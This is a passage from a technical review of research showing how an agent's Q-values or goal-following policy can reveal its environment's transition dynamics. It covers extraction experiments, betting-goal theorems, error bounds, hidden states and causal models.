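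These numbers also depend on how the rewards and the extraction procedure were designed. The deterministic version's single goal combined a target square with a different random penalty for every square, which made it far more informative than an ordinary target. For the windy version, the extraction procedure was restricted to the current square and its four neighbours, which reduced the unknowns for each action from 68 to five. *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, a poster from an earlier stage of the project, reports that perfect recovery in a 68-state grid of four rooms took 40 goals. With 35, planning in the extracted model led to detours, and with 30 it led the agent into a forbidden square.

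### Reacher and MountainCar

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state is the two joint angles, which determine the fingertip's position, and their angular velocities. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each to bring the fingertip within 0.2 of a given point. The theorem for this kind of goal would require infinitely many goals, spread over joint angles and velocities as well as fingertip positions.

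The extracted model was still very accurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.00012. Policies calculated in it were close to optimal for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a pair of angular velocities. The velocity result is the most surprising, because no training reward depended directly on velocity.

Goals defined on positions can reveal velocities because the time an arm takes to reach a point depends on how fast it is already moving. Two states with the same joint angles but different velocities therefore usually have different values. The observer cannot recover anything that has no effect on reaching the goals, such as the flickering lamp in the MuZero example. Letcher and colleagues hypothesise that a few goals defined on some variables tend to produce an accurate model of all the variables that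 depend on one another, but leave this for future work.

They also trained agents with 42 network sizes. Agents with higher average returns on the training goals strongly tended to yield extracted models with lower error (a rank correlation of −0.98). Higher returns also went with better performance on unseen goals when planning in the extracted model (a rank correlation of 0.95). We would expect this if larger networks learned more accurate Q-values, since the agent's actions and the extracted model both derive from them. All 42 sizes used the same environment and four goals, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

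MountainCar is a simpler task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its state consists only of the car's position and velocity. After training on four target positions, the extracted model had a normalised error of 0.0067. Policies derived from it were near-optimal for reaching a given velocity, for climbing the hill without exceeding a speed limit, and for going to the nearer of two positions.

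A second agent trained on four target velocities instead. The normalised error between the models extracted from the two agents was 0.00017, about 42 times smaller than the error between them and the true dynamics, 0.0072. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also share most of their errors, possibly because the same procedure was used to extract both.

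One possible source is the left edge of the track, where the car stops instantly. A smooth network could easily miss such an abrupt change. By a rough calculation, a model that left out this stop but was right everywhere else would have an error of about 0.007. This error is the squared error in each variable divided by that variable's variance, averaged over the two variables.

### Accurate models from inaccurate values

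The Reacher agent's Q-values had a normalised error of 0.57, thousands of times larger than the error of the model extracted from them. On the usual definition of normalised error, their mean squared error was more than half the variance of the true Q-values. It seems odd that such inaccurate values could produce a good model.

Part of the explanation is probably that P-learning depends on whether the values are consistent with one another, and wrong values can still be consistent. Suppose γ is 0.99, an action brings no reward, and its true Q-value is 0.7. If all the agent's values are too high by 0.2, it estimates this one as 0.9. Its estimate of the discounted value of the true next state is too high by 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, which makes it 0.898. The mismatch in the Bellman equation is therefore only 0.002, even though each value is off by 0.2. Halving all the values would leave no mismatch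 wherever the reward is zero and the episode continues. Q-learning reduces this kind of mismatch between neighbouring states, so an agent's values can become locally consistent while they are still far from correct overall. The bounds for finite environments are derived for the worst possible pattern of errors, so they don't reflect this cancellation.

The two error figures also measure different things. A state changes little in one short step, so even a crude model can have a small error relative to the whole range of states. In MountainCar, the position changes at each step by the current velocity, which is at most 0.07 on a track 1.8 units long. A model in which the car never moved would be useless for planning, yet its position error, divided by the variance of the position, would be only about 0.006, similar to the error of the extracted model. The near-optimal policies for unseen goals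 are therefore stronger evidence than the small model errors.

The extraction procedure also starts with assumptions that rule out many false models which might fit the Q-values equally well. For Reacher and MountainCar, it assumes that the dynamics are deterministic. Its network predicts the change in the state and adds it to the current state, and the predicted change is almost zero before training.

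The appendices to Letcher and colleagues' paper provide some evidence that the agent contributes most of the information. In the comparison of network sizes, the models became more accurate as the agents improved, both across sizes and during training. The extraction procedure stayed the same, so it can't explain the improvement by itself. In the windy and teleporting versions of FourRooms, the models also supported better policies when the agents had trained on more goals.

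Letcher and colleagues do not compare their models with two useful controls: a prediction of no change, and the models that the same procedure would extract from random Q-values. The second control matters because they prove that, in finite environments with enough goals, almost any set of Q-values has a unique best-fitting model, however inaccurate the values are. Finding a unique model is therefore not evidence of knowledge by itself. Even an accurate model might belong only to the observer who computes it, and not to the agent.

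Letcher and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theorems for stochastic continuous environments apply only to agents that follow the same policy for every goal, which excludes most goal-conditioned agents. Their work doesn't cover environments the agent can only partly observe, or agents that learn no Q-values, where an observer might have only the agent's actions to work from. They have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments. They also don't offer it as a substitute for model-based learning. In an earlier draft, they say that anyone who only wants a model and can interact with the environment would do better to train one from scratch. The method is more useful to someone who already has a trained agent and wants to give it new goals without extensive retraining.

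## Recovering the environment from a goal-following policy

Letcher and colleagues' method needs an agent's Q-values. Actions alone carry less information, because they show which option an agent prefers but not by how much. Suppose the floor of the six-square maze is slippery at B, so "right" leads to C with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent in B. An agent at B whose goal is C goes right, but it would do the same if the probability were 0.2.

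Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that if an agent does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer who can set the goals and see the agent's first action can estimate every transition probability of the environment with a bounded error. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent learned or how it works inside, so it also covers agents trained without a model.

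### Environment, goals and failure rate

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time.
- The agent can get from every state to every other. The slippery maze meets this condition if trips no longer end at F.
- The agent observes the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action for a given history and goal. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, have since extended the approach to random policies and hidden states.

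A goal describes what should happen, in a notation called linear temporal logic, without using rewards or discount factors. The simplest goals specify a set of states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these sub-goals in order, and it may have a choice between alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

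An agent cannot retry a step in a sequence. If the goal is to go right in state B and be in state C on the next step, an agent that ends up anywhere else on that step has failed, even if it reaches C later.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best policy:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best policy achieves the goal)

If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within this failure rate for every goal up to some depth N.

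### A bet on ten attempts

To find out how often "right" in B leads to C, the observer starts the agent in A and gives it a choice between two tasks:

- Go up first. Then try "right" in B ten times, and land in C at most k times.
- Go left first. Then try "right" in B ten times, and land in C more than k times.

In A, both first moves run into the outer wall, so they change nothing in the maze, but each commits the agent to one of the two tasks. Nayebi therefore treats the goal as a bet. The agent can always return to B and try again, because every square is reachable and there is no deadline. Even random moves would eventually get it there, so the only reasoning comes at the first step, as Cifuentes points out.

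Each task is defined by a list of sequences of ten attempts. In one sequence, for example, the agent goes right in B and is in C next, then goes right in B again and is in a state other than C next, and so on. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sequences, and each belongs to one of the two tasks depending on its number of successes. Each attempt requires two sub-goals and the first move requires one, so the goal depth is 21.

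A particular sequence with r successes has probability 0.7^r × 0.3^(10−r). The number of successes therefore follows the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of winning each bet:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k |

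An optimal agent goes left when k is 6 or less and up when k is 7 or more. The observer sees the switch at k = 7 and divides 7 by the ten attempts to get 0.7. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half, which gives 0.65 here but makes little difference over many attempts.) The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since any probability from about 0.65 to 0.74 would produce the same switch. More attempts narrow this range.

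The observer needs to see only the first move for each k, not the attempts themselves. With an optimal agent, a binary search finds the switch in at most four bets. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The proof therefore uses only a small fraction of the goals that the theorem assumes the agent can handle.

### How failures blur the switch

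An imperfect agent may choose the worse bet, but only when the two bets are nearly equal. The chances of winning them add up to 1, so an agent with failure rate δ can choose a bet only if its chance of winning is at least

(1 − δ) / (2 − δ)

For δ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.47. None of the worse bets in the table reaches it, so the agent must still switch at exactly k = 7. For δ = 0.5 the threshold falls to 0.33. The agent may then choose either bet at k = 6 and at k = 7, so the first "at most" bet can come at k = 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

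In general, the number of successes in n attempts has mean nP and standard deviation √(nP(1 − P)), where P is the transition probability. Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, to show that the switch comes within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. Dividing by n gives the error in the estimate P̂. In terms of the goal depth N = 2n + 1, it is:

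|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is √(0.42 / 90), or about 0.068. At depth 10,001 it is about 0.0068, so increasing the depth about a hundredfold makes the bound ten times smaller. The observer doesn't know P in advance but can use the worst case, P = 0.5, which gives a bound of about 0.075 at depth 101.

For δ = 0, the bound equals the standard error from watching n real attempts, and good agents generally do better than this. Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and N is large, the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√N plus a term in 1/N. At depth 101, or 50 attempts, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at exactly k = 35, which again gives 0.7.

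An agent with a high failure rate still reveals a lot about its environment if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent may achieve its goals only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at depth 901 the error bound is again 0.068. At depth 101 the bound is 0.20, though the error is at most 0.08, because the switch falls between 31 and 39 when calculated from the binomial distribution.

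### Rare transitions

The bound limits the absolute error, which can be small but still larger than the probability being estimated. Suppose taking "right" in B has a 1% chance of sending the agent to D. At depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.015, so an estimate of zero would fall within it.

The agent can bet optimally over 50 attempts without knowing about this transition. The chance that it never happens is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so "at most 0" is the better bet, as it would be if the transition were impossible. For every k, an agent that has never noticed the transition makes the same choice as one that knows its exact probability. The chance of never seeing the transition first falls below a half at 69 attempts (depth 139), and an optimal agent must then bet on "more than 0". For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, this takes 693 attempts.

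Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that have limited depth or sometimes fail need only a sparse world model that covers the more common transitions. But a rare transition, such as a fall down the stairs, may be the most important fact about a robot's environment, and these goals give it no extra weight.

At the other extreme, transitions that always or never happen are easy to recover. If P is 0 or 1, one of the two bets is certain to lose, and any agent with a failure rate below 1 must avoid it, so the bound is zero at every depth it covers. In the original maze, where the floor isn't slippery, a single attempt per transition would be enough for an observer who knew the environment was deterministic.

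### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem for myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state right after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal for every immediate goal even though its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability.

To reach some set of states on the next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there. In the slippery maze, "right" is the best way from B to C whether it works 70% of the time or 20%. The proof uses a more extreme case, an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so whatever a myopic agent does in B is compatible with all four actions leading to C 1% or 99% of the time.

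The policy still lets an observer compare actions. If the agent goes right when its goal is C, then "right" must be at least as likely as "down" to lead there. But the observer cannot turn these comparisons into numbers. The either-or bets make that possible by comparing the transition with a scale that the observer controls, the number k.

The second theorem doesn't cover depth-1 goals such as "eventually be in F", which have only one sub-goal but aren't immediate. Without a deadline, these goals require no knowledge of the dynamics either. An agent that tried all possible sequences of moves, short ones first, would eventually reach F from anywhere in the maze. It would also eventually visit D, then F, then A. A long list of destinations therefore doesn't force an agent to learn the dynamics if it has unlimited time. The bets do, because the agent must choose before an outcome it can't control.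 Discounting or counting steps, as in DG learning, adds a different kind of pressure, because wandering then worsens the agent's score.

### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents for each of 11 amounts of training, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

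They used a simpler algorithm with weaker guarantees. The agent first bets on either success or failure in a single attempt. If it bets on success, it then chooses between n successes in n attempts and k failures in k attempts, and the observer raises k until the agent prefers the successes. If the probability of success P is 0.7 and n = 10, the ten successes have probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. Two failures are more likely, at 0.09, but three are slightly less likely, at 0.027, so the agent switches at k = 3. The observer again subtracts a half from k, solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5, and gets about 0.72. Each bet now involves two sequences instead of 1,024. Cifuentes later proved an error bound for two-sequence goals of this kind.

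The average error of the recovered probabilities fell with both training and goal depth:

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All of these agents violated the theorem's main assumption, because at every depth and for every amount of training, some goals had a failure rate of 1. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them, but their average failure rate could still be low. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth at which each agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04, and found that the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that depth. The error was also lower for agents that failed less on average at depth 50. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem for average failure.

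The bets may explain how an agent can fail so badly and still have a good model. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 but the agent takes it to be 0.7. When n is 100, it switches to betting on the 100 successes at k = 30. Their true probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, less than a billionth of the 0.4³⁰ for the 30 failures, so its failure rate on this bet is practically 1. Yet the observer recovers a probability of about 0.7, off by only 0.1. Even the better bet had only about one chance in a trillion of succeeding. By contrast, one of the "at most k" and "more than k" bets always wins at least half the time.

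The experiment is weaker evidence about model-free learning, because the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and calculated its bets from those estimates. The extraction algorithm received only the agents' actions, but it was essentially inverting a known calculation. The test shows that the algorithm works even when an agent fails badly on some goals, but it can't show that an agent trained without a model would learn to bet well.

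The remaining error also seems to come mostly from the agents' own estimates. Going from depth 50 to depth 600 hardly helped, while more training did. With 100 combinations of state and action, 500 steps provide about five observations of each, and 10,000 steps provide about 100. If an outcome has probability 0.2, its observed frequency is off by about 0.13 on average after five observations and by about 0.03 after 100, close to the errors at depth 600. (This comparison assumes that the published averages cover only outcomes that can occur. Over all 20 next states, a model that predicted zero for everything would have an average error of 0.05, lower than many of the reported figures.)

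The square-root relationship therefore matches the theorem less closely than it appears to. In the theorem, deeper goals reduce the error because they allow finer bets. In the experiment, more training improved the agents' estimates, which both made the recovered model more accurate and let the agents handle deeper goals.

### A triangle with planning and inverse reinforcement learning

Richens and colleagues place their result alongside two older problems. Each of the three starts with two of the same three things, an environment's dynamics, a goal and a policy, and works out the third:

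| Problem | Given | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | dynamics and goal | policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | dynamics and policy | goal, or reward function |
| World-model recovery | goal and policy | dynamics |

Inverse reinforcement learning has a well-known ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, according to which a policy π is optimal for a list of state rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

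(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The matrix (I − γP_π)⁻¹ is the successor representation, so multiplying it by R gives the value of each state. The condition requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high after the policy's action as after action a. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, for which all behaviour is optimal.

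Amin and Singh separate two sources of this ambiguity. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant never changes what an agent does, so no observation can distinguish the resulting reward functions. Other reward functions fit the agent's behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An observer who can choose the environments needs only a few to rule these out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose objective also favours randomness in their choices. For these agents, observations in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

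Recovering the dynamics is similar to recovering the goal, except that goals and environments swap roles. If an agent in the maze goes right in B, an observer who knows the layout can't tell whether its goal is C or F. An observer who knows that the goal is F can't tell whether "right" leads to C or to E. Seeing the agent act in more environments helps the first observer, and seeing it pursue more goals helps the second. The parallel has limits, since Letcher and colleagues showed that varying the discount factor doesn't generally determine the dynamics.

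Researchers had worked on the third problem before 2025. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) describes inverse optimal control as a field that assumes an agent's rewards are known and infers its internal model of the dynamics. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred what people believe about the dynamics from their actions on tasks with known rewards. They found that a single task is not enough to identify these beliefs, since a model in which every action leads straight to the best next state can explain any action. Requiring one model to fit several tasks reduces this problem. In a study of 12 people playing the game Lunar Lander, the inferred dynamics explained the players' actions better than the game's real dynamics did.

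Reddy and colleagues were looking for the agent's beliefs, including false ones, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the true dynamics. The two approaches assume different things about the agent. Suppose an agent in the slippery maze believes that "right" in B works half the time, when it actually works 70% of the time. With ten attempts it switches at k = 5, so the observer's estimate is 0.5, which matches the agent's belief. Its bet on "at most 5" has a 15% chance of winning, compared with 85% for the alternative, so its failure rate is 0.82. A low failure rate in the real environment rules out such a mistaken agent, so the recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones. If the observer assumes only that the agent does well according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, with the same error bound.

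## How many goals, and how much skill, fix a world model

The betting proof of Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that handles a vast range of goals, sees the full state and never falls too far short of the best policy. Few real agents come close to meeting these assumptions. Several later papers weaken them, but the result is usually a larger error or a model that covers less.

### What one reward reveals

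Suppose an observer knows that the agent in the six-square maze earns its reward in F, but knows nothing about the layout. If the agent goes down in C, the observer learns that no other move there is better. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much such observations add up to. In an environment with n states and m actions, learning the best policy for one reward function gives the observer exactly

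n · log₂ m

bits of information about the transition function. Each bit halves the volume of environments that remain possible. With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy conveys 20 bits, while the transition table has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free probabilities. (The tenth probability in each row follows from the other nine.) Twenty bits exclude all but about one in a million environments. Shared evenly among 360 probabilities, however, they narrow the range of each by only about 4%.

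The proof counts policies. An agent that looks only at its current state and never randomises has mⁿ possible policies, about a million in this case. Harwood and colleagues show that each of them is the only best policy in an equal share of all possible environments, so naming the policy picks out one share in mⁿ. This takes two steps:

- Ties have no volume. The difference in value between two policies is a very smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. For any two policies there is some environment where one does better, so the difference isn't zero everywhere.
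- The shares are equal. Take any environment where the best policy goes down in C, and swap the effects of "down" and "right" there. The best policy for the new environment goes right in C and otherwise stays the same. Such swaps only relabel actions, so they turn the set of environments where one policy is best into an equally large set where another is.

The result holds for every reward function that depends on the state and isn't constant. It covers discounted reward, long-run average reward and, with a minor extra condition, total reward over a fixed number of steps.

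How much an observer learns from the policy also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. The calculation assumes a uniform prior, under which every transition table is equally likely. Harwood and colleagues extend the exact figure to any prior that treats the actions as interchangeable. An observer who already suspects that "right" usually moves the agent to the right will learn less, because some policies were more likely than others from the start. Under any prior, the observer can learn at most n log₂ m bits on average, which is the information needed to identify one of mⁿ policies.

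The uniform prior describes most mazes poorly. Almost every table drawn from it gives each action some chance of leading to every state. In the original maze, each action has one outcome, and "right" and "down" in A are equally good ways to reach F. The proof can ignore this tie only because environments with such ties have zero volume under the prior.

The ceiling is consistent with Letcher and colleagues' finding that Q-values for a single goal can determine a whole deterministic environment, because a sufficiently precise Q-value can carry any amount of information, while an action is only one choice out of m. Policies for several reward functions together convey at most the sum of what each conveys alone. Narrowing the range of each of the 360 probabilities a thousandfold takes about 3,600 bits, which requires policies for at least 180 reward functions.

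### Three ways to count goals

Multi-step bets get around the limit on one reward because they can be used to ask many more questions. Papers give very different figures for how many questions this takes, largely because they count different things. The table compares the original bets with the simpler ones from the 20-state experiment, which set a run of successes against a run of failures. Cifuentes analyses the simpler kind.

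| Count | Bets on a number of successes | Bets on two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in the class that the theorem assumes the agent can handle | doubly exponential in the goal depth | exponential in the goal depth |
| Bets the observer uses for each transition | of order n | of order n |
| Sequences that each bet lists | 2ⁿ | 2 |

Even for the maze, which has only 24 combinations of state and action, the number of goals of depth 2 has more than 80 trillion digits. But the proof requires competence only on the bets, and Nayebi puts their number on the order of n × A × S². The maze has 144 possible transitions, and 50 attempts per bet give 51 thresholds for each, which makes 7,344 bets.

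For bets on two runs, Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, where n is the number of attempts, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem. The new bound is tighter only when n is large. For an optimal agent, it is about 0.16 for 50 attempts, compared with at most 0.07 for the original bets. For 5,000 attempts, it is 0.0034, compared with 0.0071.

When the runs are long, even the better side of these simpler bets has almost no chance of winning. An agent could use a model to calculate which side to choose, but it could not learn this from rewards for winning, because it would practically never win.

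### Random choices and occasional failures

The original theorem covers only deterministic policies. An agent that tosses a coin before every bet wins at least half as often as the best policy, because the chances of the two options add up to 1. Its failure rate is therefore never above 0.5, although its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes accordingly requires a failure rate δ below 0.5 for random policies and proves that, after n attempts per bet,

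|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the bound is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. At δ = 0.4 the bound is 0.17, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 0.5. The observer also has to know how likely each first move is, and if only the moves are visible, the observer has to pose the same bet many times to find out.

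Both theorems limit the agent's failure on every single bet. Nayebi limits only the average failure rate over all transitions and thresholds, and also allows random choices. If the better side of a bet wins 85% of the time and the worse side 15%, an agent that picks the worse side one time in ten has a failure rate of about 0.08. A low average therefore means that the agent rarely picks the worse side when the difference is clear. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" for all k, subtracts a half and divides by n. For any margin h between 0 and 0.5, the average error of the resulting model is at most

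t/√n + (average failure rate)/c, plus a term of order 1/n

where t = √((1 + 2h)/(1 − 2h)) and c = 4h/(1 + 2h). The first term allows for bets that are too close to call, and the second for mistakes on the rest. With 5,000 attempts and an average failure rate of 0.05, the best choice of h gives about 0.1.

Unlike in the original theorem, deeper goals cannot make up for a fixed failure rate. Since c is never more than 1, the bound always exceeds the average failure rate. This matters in large environments. Consider an agent that knows nothing and always bets on "at most k". For a transition with probability P, it chooses wrongly at only about a share P of the thresholds. The probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so P averages 1/S, and in an environment with 100 states the agent's average failure rate is about 0.01. Yet the model recovered from it would give every transition a probability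 near zero. An average over all possible transitions is therefore not very informative unless it is well below 1/S, or unless the tests concentrate on transitions that actually occur.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, instead narrow the model to affordances, which are combinations of state and action in which the action reliably does what the agent intends. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block with nothing on top of it, whatever its current task. An agent that is competent at tasks built from such actions must encode the transition probabilities of those actions, but the result does not cover other actions.

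Their agent may also fail outright at some tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, its chance of success at a task of depth up to n is within ζ of the best possible. For any ε > 0, the chance that the error of a recovered probability reaches φ + ε is then at most

ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½√( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( δ(1 − δ) )

With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error stays below about 0.11 with a probability of at least 97%.

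The proof assumes that failures at different tasks are independent, which seems unlikely for neighbouring bets. An agent that takes the probability of "right" in B to be 0.5 instead of 0.7 bets wrongly at both k = 5 and k = 6 in ten attempts, for the same reason. The accompanying experiments show that a language model plans block-moving tasks better when the search considers only affordances. They don't test the theorem, because they don't recover a model from a policy.

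### Hidden states

Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies also holds when the agent cannot see its true state. Even in a completely dark maze, an agent that bets well must know how often "right" in B leads to C. It can then wander at random, and will eventually complete its attempts without noticing. The result holds because the goals refer to the true squares. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in the dark maze could be optimal without knowing anything about the layout. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, since wandering would no longer be the best policy.

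Nayebi defines goals in terms of observations and recovers predictions of observations instead of hidden transitions. A test is a sequence of actions and a set of observations that might follow, such as "go right twice and see a wall". A plain bet on whether the observations will follow shows only whether the agent considers them more likely than not. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which every such bet has the same best answer even though the probabilities differ.

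Adding a lottery solves this problem. The agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the test to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one, it must put the probability between 0.6 and 0.7. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered predictions is at most twice the average failure rate plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. Deep goals are unnecessary because the lottery provides the scale that the original bets got from repeated attempts. The observer must still pose a new series of bets for every test and history of interest.

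When states are hidden, an agent also needs memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a certain test succeeds 75% of the time after the first and 25% after the second. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way. If it always bets on success, its failure rate is zero after the first history and two thirds after the second, for an average of one third. Betting at random doesn't lower this average. Nayebi proves more generally that the average failure rate is at least a fixed multiple of the share of cases where memory merges such histories. To do better, an agent must keep the distinctions that would be made by a belief state, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. Control theorists had long known that a belief state is enough for optimal action. The new theorem shows that competent agents need something like one, at least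 for the tests on which they do well.

In a partly hidden environment, an observer cannot repeat such a test, because the agent may never be in the same situation twice. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment restarts after each episode, so the observer can recreate a history and test the agent again. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. Recreating an exact history can be very slow, taking about a million restarts on average if each of 20 steps has two equally likely observations. Goyal and Yadav show that the observer can accept histories that lead to approximately the same belief state, which adds a small, bounded error but reduces the number of samples exponentially.

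### New environments instead of new goals

All these theorems keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) varied the environment. They proved that if an agent's losses stay low under a rich enough family of interventions on its environment, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of what influences what.

A causal model can contain more than the transition function. Suppose part of the maze floor is sometimes wet, and a warning light is on whenever it is. The transition function gives the probability that the two appear together on the next step, but not whether the water switches on the light or something else causes both. An agent with many goals in the unchanged maze never needs that causal information. But if someone unplugs the light, an agent that relies on it has to know that the floor can still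 be wet. Nayebi notes that the transition function generally doesn't determine causal relations between parts of the same state.

A transition function gives the probability of each outcome of every action, but it doesn't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent can press button A or button B to try to open a door, and the result depends on a hidden coin toss. In one environment, either button opens the door on heads. In another, A opens it on heads and B on tails. Each button works half the time in both environments, so their transition functions are identical. But if the agent pressed A and the door opened, B would also have opened it in the first environment and not in the second. Nayebi uses a case of this kind to show that no policy for the betting goals can reveal such counterfactuals in general.

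Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which change has taken place. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, so the agent has to infer its environment from experience. The paper's first theorem concerns two environments that call for different actions in the same state. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that state, because the same memory and goal would produce the same choice.

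How much an agent's memory must differ between two environments depends on how much a mistake reduces its return. Suppose the environments require different actions at a junction that every near-optimal agent reaches after five steps, the wrong action there reduces the return from that point by at least 0.5, and γ is 0.9. An agent whose overall return is within 0.05 of optimal in both environments must choose correctly at least 83% of the time in each. The distributions of its memory states in the two environments can then overlap by at most about a third. If two environments require the same actions, the agent's memory need not differ between them, however much their dynamics differ.

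A second theorem shows that an observer can decode the local transition function from an agent's memory if that memory is sufficient to predict the values of extra goals that test what happens on the next step. If those predictions are accurate, so is the decoded model. Requiring the memory to predict these values assumes most of the result, since the values are already expected outcomes of single transitions.

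Yamin and colleagues tested both ideas in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with a goal on each arm. In half of the cases, the actions "up" and "down" have swapped effects, and the agent isn't told. They trained eight agents of each type:

| Agent | Success rate | Decoder error at the fork | Error when ignoring memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last few states and actions | 88% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
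| Recurrent network, states only | 75% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, states and actions | 78% | 0.28 | 0.48 |

An agent without memory could have reached 50% success by going down either arm, but the conflicting training signals often kept it from choosing one at the fork. Memory clearly improved both success and decoding. But the most successful agents did not have the most decodable memory, so success at these goals is only a rough guide to how much of the dynamics an observer can recover.

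When the agents first reached the fork, a classifier could not tell from their internal states which environment they were in, because the corridor provides no evidence about "up" and "down". On later visits, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory. No agent can meet the first theorem's performance standard on its first visit to the fork, because it has to guess. The agents can still succeed because a wrong first step is easy to reverse, and they learn from it which environment they are in.

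### The distance to ordinary multi-task training

Ordinary training on many goals looks quite different from a series of bets. Hindsight relabelling, for example, trains an agent to reach target states, and an agent whose goal input is a target state cannot receive an either-or bet, let alone one about the 35th success in 50 attempts. Harwood and colleagues call the original class of goals unnatural for similar reasons. Agents that follow instructions in words could at least receive such a bet, and Nayebi suggests that lottery bets might be practical for testing advanced agents in open-ended settings.

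In the 68-square FourRooms grid, 50 attempts per bet would make about 940,000 bets, but Letcher and colleagues trained their agents there on at most 20 goals. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so training that doesn't meet them may still produce an agent with an accurate model. None of these papers tests whether an agent trained without a model on ordinary goals can place the bets well.

The upper limit for ordinary rewards gives a rough idea of how much such an agent's actions could reveal. In FourRooms, the best policy for one reward conveys at most 136 bits, so 20 rewards convey at most 2,720. That is about 0.15 bits for each of the 18,224 free probabilities in an unrestricted transition table for 68 squares. But if the observer knows that every action has one certain outcome, either staying put or moving to one of four neighbouring squares, about 630 bits can specify the whole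 table. Policies for five rewards could then be enough in principle, but only if they conveyed close to the maximum of 136 bits each.

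## Whether a recoverable model is a model the agent has

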